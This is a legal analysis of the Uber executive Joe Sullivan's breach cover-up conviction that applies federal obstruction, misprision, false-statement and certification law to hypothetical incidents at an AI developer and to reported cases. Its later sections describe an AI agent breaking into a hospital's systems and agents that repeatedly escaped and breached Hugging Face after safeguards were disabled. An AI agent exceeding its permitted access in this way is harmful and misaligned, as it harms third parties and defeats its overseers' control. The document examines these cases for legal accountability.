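| Someone committed a federal felony | One hacker pleaded guilty to computer crime and testified |
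| Sullivan knew what had happened | By 15 November 2016 he knew that an outsider had got into Uber's accounts and might have taken data |
| He knew that it was a felony | He had been a federal prosecutor in a computer hacking unit and had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that gave a five-year maximum |
| He did not notify federal authorities | Nobody at Uber told the FTC, and federal officials did not know about the breach |
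| He took an affirmative step to conceal the felony | The $100,000 payment and the non-disclosure agreement |

Because of the last element, a person who knows of a felony and tells nobody has not committed misprision. The statute applies to someone who "conceals and does not" report. McKeown's paraphrase joins the two with "or", which, read literally, would make silence alone a crime. But Orrick had told the jury that it must find an affirmative act of concealment, and the difference in wording did not affect the appeal.

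Sullivan's main defence to this charge was that the agreement made the hack lawful after the fact. The federal computer crime statute punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer "without authorization", and he argued that Uber had authorised the hackers by bringing them into its bounty program. The court held that authorisation is judged at the moment of access, and nobody claimed that the hackers had permission then. McKeown added that if companies could change the terms later, they could also withdraw permission from an honest researcher who had relied on it, and extortionists could demand immunity as part of the ransom.

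Sullivan also argued that he had at least believed the agreement authorised the hackers' conduct after the fact, and so did not know of a felony. This was a better argument, because Clark had told the team that it could properly treat the hack as a bounty if it secured the data, made sure nobody had spread it further and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. But if the agreement had been meant to authorise the hackers' conduct, it would have described that conduct accurately. A year later, Sullivan also called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi.

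### Whose duty to disclose?

Sullivan's lawyers asked Orrick to tell the jury that it could convict him of obstruction for withholding information only if prosecutors proved that he personally had a duty to give that information to the FTC. Orrick refused. He reasoned that Congress had included withholding in the definition of "corruptly" without mentioning a duty, and that prosecutors were also relying on a rule that required no personal duty.

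That rule is 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), under which a person who wilfully causes someone else to do something that would be a federal crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. In *United States v. Singh* (2020), the Ninth Circuit had applied the rule to a man accused of causing a political campaign to file false disclosure reports. It was enough that the campaign had a duty to report the information, even if he had none. Both sides in Sullivan's case accepted that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the 2016 breach. Prosecutors could therefore convict him by proving that he had wilfully caused Uber not to disclose it.

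The appeal court left open whether an individual with no duty of his own can obstruct an agency by withholding information. It assumed for the sake of argument that Orrick should have given the instruction, and asked whether giving it could have changed the verdict. To convict on the disputed theory, the jurors had to find that Sullivan withheld information to obstruct the FTC's investigation of Uber. The three judges saw no reasonable way for the jurors to believe that without also believing that he had wilfully caused Uber to break its duty, so they held that any error was harmless.

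This inference about what the jurors must have believed is open to some doubt. Orrick's instruction on causing a crime defined "wilfully" as knowing that one's conduct is unlawful, while his definition of "corruptly" required only an improper purpose. The difference probably matters little for a former prosecutor who had just testified to the agency, but it could matter a lot for an engineer with no legal training.

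The open question could also help a future defendant. In *Singh*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the argument against punishing an omission without a duty "has merit", though it was considering a different obstruction statute. Other courts don't have to follow Orrick's contrary reading of § 1505, because it is a trial judge's ruling.

Sullivan also argued that he could not have caused Uber's silence because he had told Kalanick about the breach. The court rejected this argument in a footnote, saying that it did not fully answer what he was accused of withholding and had no support in law. The footnote does not elaborate, but the facts suggest why the argument failed. Uber owed the information to the FTC, and telling Uber's chief executive did not inform the FTC. Sullivan had also kept the breach from the general counsel and approved inaccurate statements to the agency. If he had given Kalanick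 and the general counsel a full account and left them to deal with the FTC, proving that he caused the company's silence would have been much harder.

### The link between the cover-up and the investigation

In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a related obstruction statute requires more than intent to obstruct. The act must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding, and the defendant must know that it is likely to. The Court gave the example of a suspect who lies to his wife about where he was, hoping that the FBI will interview her and that she will repeat the story. He intends to obstruct justice, but the lie may never reach an investigator. Lawyers call the required link between the act and the proceeding a nexus, and the Court later required one under two other obstruction statutes.

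Appeals courts disagree about whether § 1505 also requires a nexus. The Second and Seventh Circuits have held that it does. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Bhagat* (2006) that juries need no nexus instruction when the case concerns an agency rather than a court, and the Sixth Circuit has followed it. *Bhagat* bound Orrick, so he refused to instruct Sullivan's jury on a nexus.

The Justice Department defended that position at first, but in May 2024, during the appeal, it conceded that § 1505 requires a nexus. It maintained that the jury instructions as a whole had conveyed this requirement. The appeals court agreed that no extra instruction was necessary. There was only one proceeding and Sullivan knew about it, so the court reasoned that a finding that he had corruptly tried to obstruct it implied the nexus. The court also held that the evidence was sufficient for a rational jury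 to find a nexus.

Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, objected that this confuses intent with likely effect. They seem to be right on the law, because the man who lies to his wife may know about the investigation and intend to obstruct it. Some evidence also supported them on the facts. The FTC's former lead lawyer on the case testified that the bounty program "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation, and Uber had not told the FTC the details of more than 100 earlier bounties.

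The breach's relevance to the FTC's investigation matters more than the bounty program's. The FTC was investigating how Uber stored personal data, and hackers had just exploited the same weakness again on a larger scale. When the agency learned of the breach, it rewrote both its complaint and the settlement. A properly instructed jury would probably have found that hiding the breach was likely to affect the investigation.

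In *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026), the Justice Department repeated its concession but urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, arguing that the dispute was only about the wording of one set of instructions. The court refused review on 29 June 2026. Its *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons and notes no dissent. Refusing review does not decide who was right, so the appeal courts remain divided.

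The Justice Department expects that trial courts may now give clearer jury instructions. Sullivan's lawyers doubt it, because *Bhagat* still binds trial judges in the Ninth Circuit and the circuit's model instructions still omit the nexus requirement. A California executive could therefore face a jury that has not been told to consider whether the concealment was likely to affect the investigation.

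### The sentence

The government asked for prison, but on 4 May 2023 Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, according to the judgment in the *Appendix*. One law firm's summary wrongly gives the probation as three months.

Sauer and colleagues quote Orrick as saying at the hearing that anyone who thought the case was about "judgment calls" did not understand what had happened, and that "Nobody is above the law." He warned that if he had a similar case the next day, the defendant would go to prison even with the character of Pope Francis. That suggests that Sullivan's good character and the novelty of the prosecution had both counted in his favour.

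At the same hearing, Orrick called the response to the breach very successful because the stolen data had not got out. He also said that the non-disclosure agreement "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem. These remarks are in tension with the verdict, and Sullivan's lawyers argue that Orrick was rejecting the government's central theory. The Justice Department replies that Orrick was only observing that Sullivan had contained the breach.

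The department's reading doesn't account for Orrick's statement about the agreement in May. Four months earlier, he had cited the agreement and the payment as evidence of the affirmative concealment that misprision requires. The two positions are compatible, because in January he was mainly asking what a rational jury could find, while in May he was giving his own view. But his view in May shows that an experienced judge who had heard all the evidence could regard this key document as a reasonable way to protect customers.

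### Was the conviction fair?

Prosecutors also charged one of the hackers, but the appeals court's opinion mentions no charges against anyone else at Uber. The in-house lawyer who described Sullivan's edits to the agreement testified under an immunity deal, according to Dwyer.

Sullivan's lawyers complain that the government convicted him for "doing his job". Swaminathan and colleagues point out that 31 other employees knew about the incident as it unfolded. They included Kalanick, who approved the payment according to the petition, and two in-house lawyers, one of whom was managing the FTC matter. Sullivan's team kept detailed records, and the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose an incident.

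These facts don't give Sullivan a legal defence, because a false statement is still false if other people know the truth. But if Kalanick knew what Sullivan knew and approved the payment, it is fair to ask why only Sullivan stood trial. It may be because he left the most evidence. He had testified to the FTC, insisted on wording he had been warned was false, and misled the next chief executive.

Sauer and colleagues answered that the conduct was illegal whether or not it was part of his job, and that it evidently was not part of his job, since Uber fired him when the truth came out. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because the executive who fired him was not in charge at the time of the conduct.

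The verdict caused "considerable consternation in the cybersecurity community", according to Dwyer, who prosecuted computer crime at the Justice Department and now advises companies that suffer breaches. Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in the appeal.

Dwyer was not very worried about the obstruction charge, since most lawyers would already tell a client under investigation to report a significant new breach to the same regulator. Misprision troubled him far more. Almost any intrusion is a felony, and some large companies face attempts every day. A company may pay a ransom partly to stop criminals from publishing its customers' data, ask a researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement, or limit which employees know about an incident while it investigates. Prosecutors could present any of these as a step taken to conceal a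 felony, even if no law required the company to report the intrusion.

Dwyer's worry about the breadth of misprision is justified, even though Sullivan is a poor example of an innocent person caught by it. Sullivan's agreement contained a falsehood, unlike most confidentiality agreements, but misprision requires concealment, which need not involve a lie. In his order, Orrick cited the payment and the hackers' promise to keep quiet as proof of the affirmative step, and such promises are common in bounty agreements.

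After the verdict, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said her office expected companies to alert customers and the authorities when hackers steal data, and would not tolerate executives who conceal important information from the public. Dwyer objected that no general federal law required such reports at the time of the breach. He wanted the Justice Department to promise in writing that it would charge hacking victims only for intentional falsehoods or similar bad faith.

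### How far the case reaches

Uber's duty to report breaches came from an investigation that was already under way, and its existence was not in dispute. The conviction did not create that duty. Changing two facts shows how much the conviction depended on the investigation and how much on Sullivan's own acts.

| | Sullivan tells nobody and does nothing else | Sullivan pays the hackers for silence |
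|---|---|---|
| **FTC investigation pending** | Possibly obstruction, if he wilfully caused Uber to withhold what it had to disclose; not misprision | Obstruction and misprision, as the jury found |
| **No investigation pending** | Neither crime | Misprision, but not obstruction under § 1505 |

The appeal court did not settle the upper left case. Prosecutors could still use the causation rule there, but they would have no payment or doctored agreement to help prove the executive's intent. The court also declined to decide whether a bounty program can authorise a researcher's access in advance, so an honest program may still protect its participants.

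In the lower left case, an executive who learns of a serious breach before any agency is investigating and simply keeps quiet commits neither of Sullivan's crimes. In the lower right case, the prosecution would rest entirely on misprision, which requires that someone else has committed a felony. Uber's attackers were people, and one had pleaded guilty before Sullivan's trial.

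## How existing crimes apply to stolen weights, dangerous findings and misbehaving models

Misprision requires an underlying felony, which is easy to show when a person steals a model but doubtful when an AI agent breaks into a hospital. Obstruction under § 1505 requires a pending proceeding. Two other federal crimes, making false statements to the government and falsifying records, require neither a felony nor a pending proceeding. These four crimes work fairly well against an executive who doctors evidence, but poorly against one who lies only to the public, and they seldom apply to one who says nothing.

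### False statements and falsified records

18 U.S.C. § 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The speaker need not be under oath or obliged to answer. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if no official believed it. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The section also punishes anyone who conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the federal appeal court in Washington held that this requires a legal duty to disclose the fact. An executive who volunteers nothing is therefore usually not liable under this section.

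Congress created 18 U.S.C. § 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The section makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal agency's business. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times the maximum for obstruction under § 1505. The investigation need not have begun, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), the Second Circuit held that prosecutors need not show that a federal investigation existed or was likely, though they must still show that the accused meant to influence one.

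The table applies the four crimes to Calder's incidents, on the assumption that no federal agency or congressional committee is investigating the company.

| | Stolen weights | Virus test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the executive did** | Relabelled the theft and deleted records | Signed a false public report | Kept quiet |
| **Obstruction (§ 1505)** | No | No | No |
| **Misprision (§ 4)** | Probably | No | No |
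| **False statements (§ 1001)** | Not unless the false log reaches the federal government | Not unless the report goes to the federal government | No |
| **Falsifying records (§ 1519)** | Yes, if she meant to influence a federal investigation | Only if she meant to influence a federal matter | No |

### Stolen weights

The theft is the easiest of the three incidents to prosecute. Someone who breaks into a developer's systems to copy a frontier model commits the same felony as Uber's attackers, and stealing a trade secret is a separate federal felony. Calder's head of security knows that an outsider has taken the weights, and she has told no federal authority. Relabelling the theft and deleting the transfer records are affirmative steps to conceal it, so most of the elements of misprision are present.

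Her liability also depends on what she knew about the law. As McKeown explained in Sullivan's appeal, the accused must know that the crime carries more than a year in prison, though not the exact maximum. Unlike Sullivan, who had prosecuted hackers, an engineer who rose to run Calder's security could say that she had never thought about sentences. But a jury could infer from her experience that she knew stealing a frontier model was a serious crime.

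A bigger difficulty is that prosecutors must prove the theft, and she may have deleted the evidence. If nobody catches Calder's thief, § 1519 is the better charge because it punishes the deletion and does not require proof of a theft.

However, her guilt under § 1519 depends on why she deleted the records. She is guilty if she did it because she expected the FBI to ask for them, but not if she was thinking only of her job or of what Calder's board would say. People often have both motives, and a jury would have to infer hers from messages, timing and her knowledge of how investigations into such thefts normally begin.

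Section 1001 does not cover the false log entry while it stays inside Calder, because she has told the federal government nothing. The statute would apply if an FBI agent asked her about the intrusion and she repeated the false story. If a Calder lawyer gave the FBI the log without knowing the entry was false, prosecutors could try to use the causation rule from Sullivan's case to argue that she had wilfully caused the false statement.

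Little of this applies when executives keep a theft quiet without disguising it, as OpenAI's experience shows. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models, so the theft did not include model weights.

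According to the newspaper, executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The hacker probably committed a felony, but nothing in that account amounts to an affirmative act of concealment by the executives, who told the whole staff. On the reported facts, their silence outside the company, which lasted more than a year, was lawful. Their reason for not calling the FBI was still weak, because a company can easily be wrong about whom a hacker works for, and the FBI is better placed to find out.

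A thief can also be an insider. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. When the suspect is a person, as in this case, a colleague who learned of an actual theft and helped cover it up could face a misprision charge.

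### The virus test

A misprision charge would fail in the virus-test case because the test did not reveal a crime. Discovering that a model could help a novice make a virus is not a felony, and no general federal statute makes it a crime to launch such a model.

A customer who later used the model to make the virus would commit a felony, but the head of research would probably not be an accomplice merely because she had known of the risk. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions to show what is required beyond knowledge. Managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, edited the ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies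 after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial. Selling a general-purpose model to the public looks much more like FedEx's conduct than Backpage's.

The head of research published the false report under a state law that requires such reports to be made public, and § 1001 does not punish lies to the public. If she sent the same document to a federal agency that was evaluating Calder's model, she could face five years in prison, even if Calder had volunteered for the evaluation. The rule is hard to defend, because it makes the lie a federal crime when one official receives it but not when millions of users rely on it. Fraud law may cover some of those users, but prosecutors would have to prove a scheme to obtain money or property. Securities law protects investors, but prosecutors would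 have to prove that the deception was material to them.

Calder would also dispute that the report was false. Test results of this kind need interpretation, including judgements about how much help is "serious" and how much of it a novice could have found in a library. If the report had given only her own judgement that the risk was acceptable, prosecutors would have to prove that she did not hold that view. But it stated that the tests had found no such risk, which prosecutors can check against a document, and her own testers had told her two weeks earlier that they had found one.

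Section 1519 might apply even if no federal agency received the report. The FTC's consumer protection work covers deceptive claims about safety, so if the head of research falsified the report to keep the agency from opening an inquiry, she intended to influence a federal matter. But most people who write a misleading launch document are thinking about the launch, so this charge would be hard to support without a message that mentions regulators.

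### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

The nearest precedent for a safety report that omits the worst fact comes from self-driving cars. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

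Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a November 2024 announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said that on the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

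Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, which weakens any claim that it was trying to keep information from the agency. But it did not correct the written report, and its next one, ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging. According to the consent order between Cruise and NHTSA, Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its report of 3 November. In the order, NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports.

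Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, which is the language of § 1519. Cruise admitted the charge and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million, as ABC News' *NHTSA* reported.

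The announcement names no individual defendant. In it, a Transportation Department investigator said the agreement held Cruise "and its employees accountable", but the only consequence the announcement mentions for employees is that those Cruise identified as responsible no longer worked there. The prosecutors counted their departure in the company's favour.

The announcement does not explain why prosecutors charged no individuals, but proving intent was probably an obstacle. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, reported that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that executives or employees had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that staff had meant to let the video show what happened rather than describe it themselves. Ten months later Cruise admitted a crime that requires an intent to influence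 an investigation. A company can accept such a charge to settle a case, but prosecutors might still be unable to prove beyond reasonable doubt that any one person who worked on Cruise's report had that intent.

The reporting rule is the most useful part of the case for AI developers. NHTSA required reports to describe what happened after the crash, so leaving out the dragging made Cruise's report false. If the rule had required only a short description of the collision, Cruise would have had a much better defence. AI developers have no equivalent federal rule yet. California's required incident reports go to a state office, so a false one would not ordinarily violate § 1001 or § 1519.

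### Can an AI agent commit a felony?

To convict someone of misprision, prosecutors must show that "the principal committed and completed the felony alleged", in the words of an older case that McKeown quoted. This was not a problem at Uber, but in the case of the hospital's booking system there may have been no principal, meaning no one who committed the underlying crime.

The hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Dictionary Act, which defines common terms in federal statutes, defines "whoever" to include individuals, companies and other associations, but does not list software. The crime also requires intent, and no court has found that an AI model has a guilty mind. A prosecutor could argue that a transcript of the agent planning the intrusion is enough to show that it acted "intentionally". But courts resolve serious doubt about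 the reach of a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and here it is doubtful whether the statute covers an AI agent at all.

The agent's conduct also does not automatically become Calder's crime, because an AI "agent" is not legally an employee or an agent. Just Security describes a potential accountability gap, in which an AI system causes real damage to victims but there is no obvious person to punish.

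If this argument is right, Calder's chief executive would not be concealing a felony by paying the hospital's computer manager $100,000 to keep quiet and having him sign a statement that the agent had copied nothing. That result is strange, because the conduct would closely resemble Sullivan's and the hospital would have lost the same files as if a human burglar had taken them.

The exceptions to this argument all depend on finding a human who was at fault. If a Calder engineer had told the agent to get into the hospital's system, the engineer would have committed the felony and the agent would have been a tool. The causation rule in § 2(b) supports this result, because it covers anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" and does not specify that a person must do the act. An executive who then covered up for the engineer could be guilty of misprision.

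A human could also commit a new felony after the agent's intrusion. An employee who found the hospital's passwords among the agent's files and used them to log in would be an ordinary hacker. A manager who knew the agent was inside the hospital's system and let it continue is a harder case, since allowing something is not clearly the same as causing it. If he had deliberately avoided finding out where the agent was, prosecutors could argue that his wilful blindness amounted to knowledge.

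Carelessness would not be enough. Just Security discusses attempts to prosecute people for dangers they had created but did not intend. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge the company behind a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and charged the backup driver instead. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times.

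A developer that kept running an agent after it had repeatedly escaped would resemble Knoller more than Ford. But both were state prosecutions over deaths, and misprision applies only to federal felonies. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, so a developer that was only reckless has not violated it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's critics can point to disabled safeguards and missed warnings, but no public evidence shows that an employee meant the agents to break into Hugging Face. If none did, it is hard to see what felony anyone could have concealed.

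No court seems to have decided the point. An executive would be unwise to rely on the argument, because the facts that defeat it may come out only after the cover-up. One such fact would be an engineer's careless instruction that looks deliberate in hindsight.

### How a federal investigation changes the answers

The chief executive who kept quiet about the hospital did so lawfully, but concealing the incident from a federal investigation could be a crime. If the FTC demanded Calder's records of security incidents, Calder would have to hand over the internal write-up unless it had a valid objection. If the chief executive told his staff to withhold the write-up so as to mislead the agency, he would cause Calder to break that duty, which is the theory the appeal court accepted in Sullivan's case. Destroying the write-up could violate § 1519, and a letter falsely stating that Calder had produced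 everything could violate § 1001. None of these crimes would depend on whether the agent had committed a felony.

These offences can also arise in civil cases. In 2016 Ralph Groen, a former vice president of the bus company Coach USA, pleaded guilty to concealing and trying to destroy documents and to giving false testimony in a civil antitrust case, according to the National Law Review's *Criminal Charges for Executive Stemming from Discovery Responses*. The company had twice told its managers to preserve documents, but Groen had told subordinates to destroy backup tapes of emails. Like Sullivan, he was personally involved in a specific act that prosecutors could prove.

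The FTC is now investigating two AI developers, as it once investigated Uber. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to look for unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

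On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony matters for personal liability because it ties a named person to particular statements. Sullivan's testimony, for example, made it much harder for him to claim he did not see why the FTC would care.

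Anyone who corruptly interfered with the FTC investigation could face a federal obstruction charge. Courts have long treated the agency's investigations as proceedings under § 1505, including in *United States v. Fruchtman* (1970). The date an executive learned of the investigation would matter. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC launched the probe in the summer but announced it only about two weeks before the subpoenas. Someone who withheld information in August without knowing of the probe could not have obstructed it.

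A congressional inquiry can also support the charge, because § 1505 separately protects investigations by either house of Congress or its committees. In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and requested a wide range of documents (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Section 1001 also applies to false statements in such an investigation. Defence lawyers might argue that a letter from one senator is not yet a committee inquiry, but an executive who answered it falsely would be taking a serious risk.

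On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state is looking for violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

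Neither state investigation is a proceeding before a federal agency, so interfering with one would not violate § 1505. State law would govern, and penalties would vary by state. A person who destroyed documents in response to a state subpoena could still face a § 1519 charge if they also meant to keep the documents from the FTC.

In September Katherine Robertson, who has served as Marshall's chief counsel, said that OpenAI had not turned over everything Alabama had asked for (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Her statement is one side's account of an unfinished exchange. Companies routinely negotiate the scope of subpoenas, and an incomplete response is obstruction only if it has a corrupt purpose. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic has obstructed any of these investigations.

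The investigations create uneven incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic now have to account for past incidents to a federal agency, and anyone who deliberately hides one risks prison. A competitor that has received no demand faces no such risk for staying silent about an identical incident. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may not have to disclose an incident that falls outside the wording or dates of the demands.

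The Trump administration has tried to close that gap. In early October its Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and remedy incidents immediately, according to Curi. A prosecutor would need to identify the law behind that mandate, because an announcement alone does not normally create a duty whose breach is punishable by prison. The government could, however, write the same requirement into its contracts with AI companies.

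### What a new offence would have to add

Although existing law has gaps, it already severely punishes an executive who lies to federal investigators or destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation. Another crime covering the same conduct would add little, since destroying records carries up to 20 years in prison, longer than any plausible new offence would.

The largest gap is silence before any investigation begins. Calder's chief executive can read that an agent has copied a hospital's staff files, tell no one and commit none of the four crimes. Congress would have to create a duty to report such incidents before it could sensibly punish an executive for deliberately ignoring that duty. It would also need to specify which federal agency receives the reports and what they must contain, as NHTSA's rule did, so that leaving out the worst fact would make a report false.

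A new offence would also have to apply even if no one had committed a felony. Misprision covers concealing a person's theft of a model, but not a dangerous test result and probably not an intrusion by an AI agent acting alone. Prosecutors should not have to prove that a model had a guilty mind, or find an engineer to blame, to charge an executive who hid the model's actions.

Existing law also leaves a gap for lies told outside federal matters. The head of research's false report misled everyone who used the model, but prosecutors could not use § 1001 unless she had also made the false statement in a federal matter. A new offence could cover knowingly false statements in the safety reports that developers must publish, wherever they publish them. It would have to allow for honest disagreement about what a test showed.

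The hardest gap to close is proof against an individual. At Cruise, several employees contributed to a report that the company later admitted was false, and prosecutors charged none of them. At OpenAI, different teams knew different parts of what the agents had done. Unless the law makes a particular person responsible for finding out and vouching for what the company knows, an offence that requires knowledge will mostly catch people who, like Sullivan, left a record of their deceptions.

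## Signed certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

US securities law already requires chief executives and chief financial officers to sign statements vouching for the regular reports their companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Congress introduced this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told a congressional hearing that he knew of no arrangements designed to hide the company's debts.

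A certification assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Executives know their names will be on the report, which gives them a reason to question their subordinates. Many companies also make divisional managers sign smaller certificates. A chief executive who signs a false report can still claim that someone deceived him, but he cannot safely claim that he never asked, because he also signed a statement that he had a working system for finding out.

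### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the Act applies to annual and quarterly reports. The two officers affirm that:

1. They have reviewed the report.
2. As far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
3. As far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.
4. They are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have recently evaluated whether they work.
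5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

The SEC's rules extend the fourth statement beyond accounting to "disclosure controls", the procedures for informing the people who decide what to disclose of anything the company must report. These procedures can cover news of a security breach.

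The words "as far as they know" protect an officer deceived by subordinates, but they do not apply to the statement about evaluating controls. In 2014 the SEC accused Marc Sherman, chief executive of the computer equipment company QSGI, of vouching for an evaluation in which he had taken no part. The SEC did not have to prove that the company's profits were wrong to support that accusation.

Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. The SEC can sue over a false certification, and prosecutors can charge a wilful violation under the general penalty clause of securities law. Section 906, now 18 U.S.C. § 1350, created a separate crime. It requires the same two officers, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, to certify that the company's periodic report complies fully with the law and fairly presents its finances.

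| What prosecutors must prove under section 906 | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The officer certified the report knowing that it did not meet the requirements | 10 years | $1 million |
| The officer knew this and certified the report "willfully" | 20 years | $5 million |

The Act does not define "willfully", which in criminal law usually means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. Few chief executives could know that a report was false and still think it legal to certify it, so in practice whether the maximum sentence is 10 or 20 years may depend on which charge the prosecutor chooses. Carelessness is not enough for either charge, but deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge.

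### Why section 906 has produced few convictions

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. Prosecutors said that the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Scrushy had signed the certifications, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew the accounts were false. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy argued that they had committed the fraud and hidden it from him, and an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005.

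The certification may have had more effect on Weston Smith, then the finance chief, than on Scrushy. Smith testified that he had balked at signing in August 2002 and that Scrushy talked him into it. He went to prosecutors the following March, and the fraud came out. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that a second signature can matter even when the first signatory is not convicted.

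In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found Scrushy liable in a shareholders' lawsuit and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors have sometimes won such cases. In 2017 a New York jury convicted Brian Block, the former finance chief of American Realty Capital Properties, of securities fraud and of submitting false certifications, among other charges. He had inserted made-up figures into a spreadsheet to hide an error in earlier results, and the company's chief accounting officer testified against him. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Like Sullivan at Uber, Block had personally taken part in the deception.

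Convictions under section 906 are rare partly because it adds little to a prosecutor's options. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts has usually also committed securities fraud or wire fraud, and the maximum sentences for those crimes are at least as long. This reason would apply less strongly to AI incidents, since a lie about a dangerous model may not defraud anyone of money.

The other reason would still apply. Frankel (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's lost promise*, an article for Reuters, pointed to the internal compliance systems that companies built after the Act. These systems bring information to the chief executive, but they also protect him when that information is wrong, because he can argue that he honestly relied on a file of signed assurances from subordinates.

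### Whether signatures make companies more honest

On 27 June 2002, before the Act was passed, the SEC ordered the leaders of about 950 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with a deadline of 14 August. They found no significant unusual movements in share prices or trading when companies certified or failed to certify. One explanation is that investors already knew which companies had doubtful accounts.

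Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got a different result in a 2006 study of 42 bank holding companies covered by the same order. Their shares rose by about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent more than expected when they certified, with larger gains at banks whose business was harder for outsiders to assess. Frontier developers are also hard to assess from outside, so Hirtle's result may be the better guide. But both studies measured whether investors learned something from the certifications. Executives could have become more honest without share prices moving, particularly if investors had expected them to.

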